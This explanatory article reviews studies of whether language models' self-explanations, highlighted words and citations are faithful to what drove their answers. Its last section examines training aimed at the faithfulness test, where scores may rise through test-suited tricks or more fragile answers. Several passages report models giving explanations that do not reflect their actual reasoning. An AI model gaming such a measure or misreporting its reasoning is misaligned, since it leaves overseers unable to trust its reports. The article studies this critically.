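Doi and colleagues tested Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models classified the sentiment of tweets, the relationship between two sentences (SNLI) and the topic of news headlines (AGNews). Each explanation was limited to one word, so that a model couldn't pass by redacting most of the text. Depending on the model and task, redacting the word the model had listed changed the label in 12% to 25% of cases. When the model redacted a word itself, the label changed in 10% to 32% of cases.

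These rates are low partly because there was often no single word that would have changed the label. Doi and colleagues also redacted each word in turn to find the most influential one. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, redacting that word changed the label in 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. With only two classes, the word that lowers the predicted label's probability most is also the one most likely to reverse the prediction, so these figures are close to the maximum for a single word. Redacting the word the model chose changed the label in 9% to 13% of cases, about 30% to 44% as often. The models therefore often failed to name the most influential word when redacting it would have changed the label. The main results don't compare the models' choices with randomly chosen words, so they don't show how much better than chance those choices were.

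The rates also exclude explanations that broke the instructions, for example by listing words that weren't in the text. Doi and colleagues count these as failures to follow instructions rather than as unfaithful explanations, but someone who relies on a chatbot's highlights would still encounter them.

Tulu-2 dates from 2023, and all the models in the earlier studies below date from 2024 or before. Their results may not hold for the much stronger models in use in late 2026.

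### The earlier studies

Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from SST and give every word an importance score. They tested scoring the words before classifying the sentence and after. They compared ChatGPT's scores with those from LIME and occlusion.

| Scores from | Explanation first: comprehensiveness | Explanation first: sufficiency | Answer first: comprehensiveness | Answer first: sufficiency |
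|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's, although LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation. When ChatGPT only listed the most important words, the list had lower comprehensiveness than LIME's top words but slightly better sufficiency.

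The three methods got similar scores even though they disagreed strongly about which words mattered. ChatGPT's stated confidence was usually a round number that hardly changed when words were removed. For "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", it was 0.90, and it was still 0.80 after "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" were removed. In the explanation-first set-up, removing a single word had no effect for 82.6% of words. Huang and colleagues suspect that the test can't separate good explanations from bad ones under these conditions.

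Asking for an explanation also changed the classifier. ChatGPT was 92% accurate when it only had to classify the sentence, 88% when it also had to score the words afterwards, and 85% when it scored them first. With 100 sentences, the two orders differ by only three correct answers. But the results illustrate a general problem that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A model with a different prompt is in effect a different model, so the explanation may not apply to the answer the user would have received without asking for one.

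Madsen and colleagues ran their redaction test on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used IMDb reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and RTE, in which the model decides whether one text follows from another. They kept only texts a model had classified correctly.

No model was reliable throughout. The largest Llama 2 model listed words faithfully on RTE and bAbI-1 but not on film reviews or MCTest. On film reviews, Mistral was far better than the others at listing the important words, while the larger Falcon model did best when it redacted the text itself. Madsen and colleagues conclude that self-explanations "should not be trusted in general". They add that a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. Changing the prompt's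 wording made little difference for the largest Llama 2 model.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, compared self-explanations with human highlights and with three attribution methods based on gradients or attention. They tested two Gemma models and Llama 3, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 200 food recall notices and 200 film review excerpts. They masked the text in steps of 20%, starting with either the most or the least important tokens.

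They did not find the attribution methods more faithful than the models' own highlights. By contrast, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), as cited in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* by Kamp and colleagues, found attribution methods more faithful than prompted self-explanations. The studies used different models, tasks and attribution methods, any of which could account for the disagreement.

Randl and colleagues also asked the models for counterfactuals, versions of the text with as few changes as possible that would receive a different label. The changed words indicate what mattered. The new text changed the label of film reviews in 95% of cases for the larger Gemma model and 94% for Llama 3, but the rates for food recalls were only 41% and 29%. Llama 3 sometimes replaced "salmonella" with "E. coli", which is the right word to change but leaves the recall in the class of biological hazards.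 The Gemma models sometimes just put the word in bold. Users can at least check a counterfactual easily by submitting it as a new text.

### Self-knowledge or imitation?

The words that people had highlighted also scored well in Randl and colleagues' masking tests. The researchers therefore suggest that when self-explanations are faithful, it is because the models imitate human judgement. A model that has learned to classify reviews as people do and to give the reasons people give will often name words that influenced its answer, even without access to how it reached that answer.

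Two other results fit this account. In some prompts, Madsen and colleagues asked the largest Llama 2 model how it would classify the text, and in others how a human would. The wording made little difference to how faithful the explanations were, though the first version might have produced more faithful ones if the model could draw on knowledge of itself. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT copied importance scores from the worked examples in its prompt. In one example, "great" had a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT gave the word the same score in a new review.

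If "dull" decided the classification and the model highlights "dull", the rationale is faithful, even if the model chose the word by imitating human explanations. Imitation can mislead when the model uses evidence that people wouldn't mention. A model that relies on the "3/10" at the end of a review but has learned to highlight adjectives will still highlight "dull". Developers most need explanations in such cases, and average scores on ordinary reviews reveal little about them.

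### When a low score is misleading

A language model has learned facts in training that a small classifier lacks, and these can affect the test. Suppose a user supplies an article about the Titanic and asks when the ship sank. The model answers "1912" and highlights the date in the article. When the date is redacted, the model still answers "1912" because it learned the date in training. The highlight fails the test, although the model may well have used the date in the article the first time.

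If the model gives the same answer without the article, redaction can't show whether it used the article. Another test is to change the date in the article to 1913. If the answer changes to match, the model can take the date from the article. If it doesn't, the model may have answered from memory because the error was obvious, so the test wouldn't show whether it used the correct text.

Models can also guess missing words from the surrounding text. Huang and colleagues give this as one likely reason why ChatGPT's answers changed so little, since it may have treated the gaps as typing errors. In "The plot is REDACTED and I nearly fell asleep", for example, the missing word is easy to guess. A low comprehensiveness score for such a word means that it was replaceable, just as "dull" is in a text that also contains "tedious".

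If a model detects that a review has been redacted and answers "unknown", the effect on the scores depends on which words were removed. If only "dull" and "tedious" remain, the answer counts against their sufficiency, even if those words decided the original classification. If "dull" and "tedious" were removed, the same answer counts as a success for comprehensiveness. A model that answered "unknown" whenever the text contained a placeholder would pass Madsen and colleagues' test with any list of words.

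When Randl and colleagues masked texts completely, Llama 3 reported that the text was missing for 83% of food recalls but only 19% of film reviews. The smaller Gemma model classified every fully masked recall as a biological hazard. About 30% of the recalls had already received that label, so masking them completely left their label unchanged. Rates of changed answers are therefore hard to compare between tasks, and even harder to compare between models.

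Madsen and colleagues offer some evidence that placeholders didn't distort their results. Telling the model that a text might contain redacted words hardly affected its accuracy on whole texts. They also got similar results whether a program or the model inserted the placeholders, and they argue that text written by the model should not be unfamiliar to it. But both versions contain the same placeholder, so both could make the model hedge in the same way. Redacting an equal number of random words would be a better check. If the model answers "unknown" just as often, those answers don't depend on which words it highlighted.

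### Citing sources for long answers

Chatbots that answer from documents often cite source sentences for each statement. These citations are also extractive rationales, but they consist of whole sentences and explain a statement instead of a label. The probability of a statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is usually tiny, so logarithms are easier to compare.

ContextCite estimates the effect of each source by ablation: it removes sources and measures how the probability of the answer changes. The resulting attribution is an external measurement rather than a self-explanation, but the model's own citations can be compared with it.

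SelfCite (2025) uses ablation to improve the citations themselves. It rewards a citation if removing the cited sentences makes the statement less probable and if those sentences alone keep it probable. These are the conditions for good comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In logarithms, a reward that combines them can be written as:

[log p(all sources) − log p(without cited)] − [log p(all sources) − log p(cited only)] = log p(cited only) − log p(without cited)

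Each p is the probability of the same statement given the sources in brackets. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.60 with all the sources, 0.06 without the cited sentence and 0.50 with that sentence alone. The first difference is 2.30, the second is 0.18, and the reward is 2.12. As with any rationale, the reward needs a limit on citation length, because citing every source would also score well.

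The memory problem is worse here than for film reviews, because long answers often include common knowledge. If a model writes that the Titanic sank in 1912 and cites the right sentence, removing that sentence may hardly lower the statement's probability. The citation then gets a low score, even though it would help a reader check the date.

A citation can be faithful even when the model has misread the source. Suppose a sentence reports that a drug did not reduce deaths, and the model writes that it did. The false statement may depend entirely on that sentence, in which case citing it earns a high reward. The citation correctly identifies where the statement came from, but readers usually take a citation to mean that the source supports the statement, which ablation scores don't measure.

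### What happens when the test becomes the target?

Doi and colleagues trained their models to meet the test's criterion for a good answer. For each text, they used redaction to find the most influential word, then trained the model to name that word (or to redact it) after giving its own classification. They trained each model on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 from its original training data. The table shows how often redacting the chosen word changed the label.

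| Model and task | Word listed: before | Word listed: after | Word redacted: before | Word redacted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 10.2% | 27.1% |
| 7B, SNLI | 19.9% | 45.7% | 24.4% | 35.5% |
| 7B, AGNews | 24.8% | 19.9% | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| 13B, tweets | 14.0% | 25.5% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| 13B, SNLI | 17.7% | 29.9% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| 13B, AGNews | 18.5% | 28.1% | 14.9% | 26.5% |

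Most of the rates rose, several substantially. Training on the correct labels instead usually brought little or no improvement, so further practice at the tasks doesn't explain the gains. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. After the larger model learned to list influential words in tweets, its rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI and 4.4 on AGNews. Models trained only to list words also became better at redacting them and at writing counterfactuals.

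To check whether the models had merely learned tricks that suit the test, Doi and colleagues looked at the words in successful explanations and found that they varied sensibly. The larger model, trained on tweets, selected words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news headlines. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign of a more general ability. But a model that always selected the word most typical of the predicted class, as Hsia and colleagues' selector did, would produce the same pattern.

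A score can also rise because the model's answers have become easier to change. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy, but in its AGNews results, training the larger model to list influential words lowered its accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7%. A model that is less confident in classifying headlines may change its answer when almost any word is removed. The gains in *UNIREX* were ambiguous in the same way. Scoring random words on Tulu-2 before and after training would show how much of the gain came from better explanations.

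The same concern applies to any system that uses ablation to reward citations. If the same parameters produce the citations, the statements and the reward, training can raise the reward by making the answers more fragile. This can't happen if training changes only which sentences the model cites and a fixed copy of the model computes the probabilities. Even then, the reward isn't independent evidence that the citations are faithful, because training has selected citations that score well on it. One independent check would be to add to a single source a fact that the model couldn't otherwise know, ask a question that depends on it, and see whether the model cites that source.
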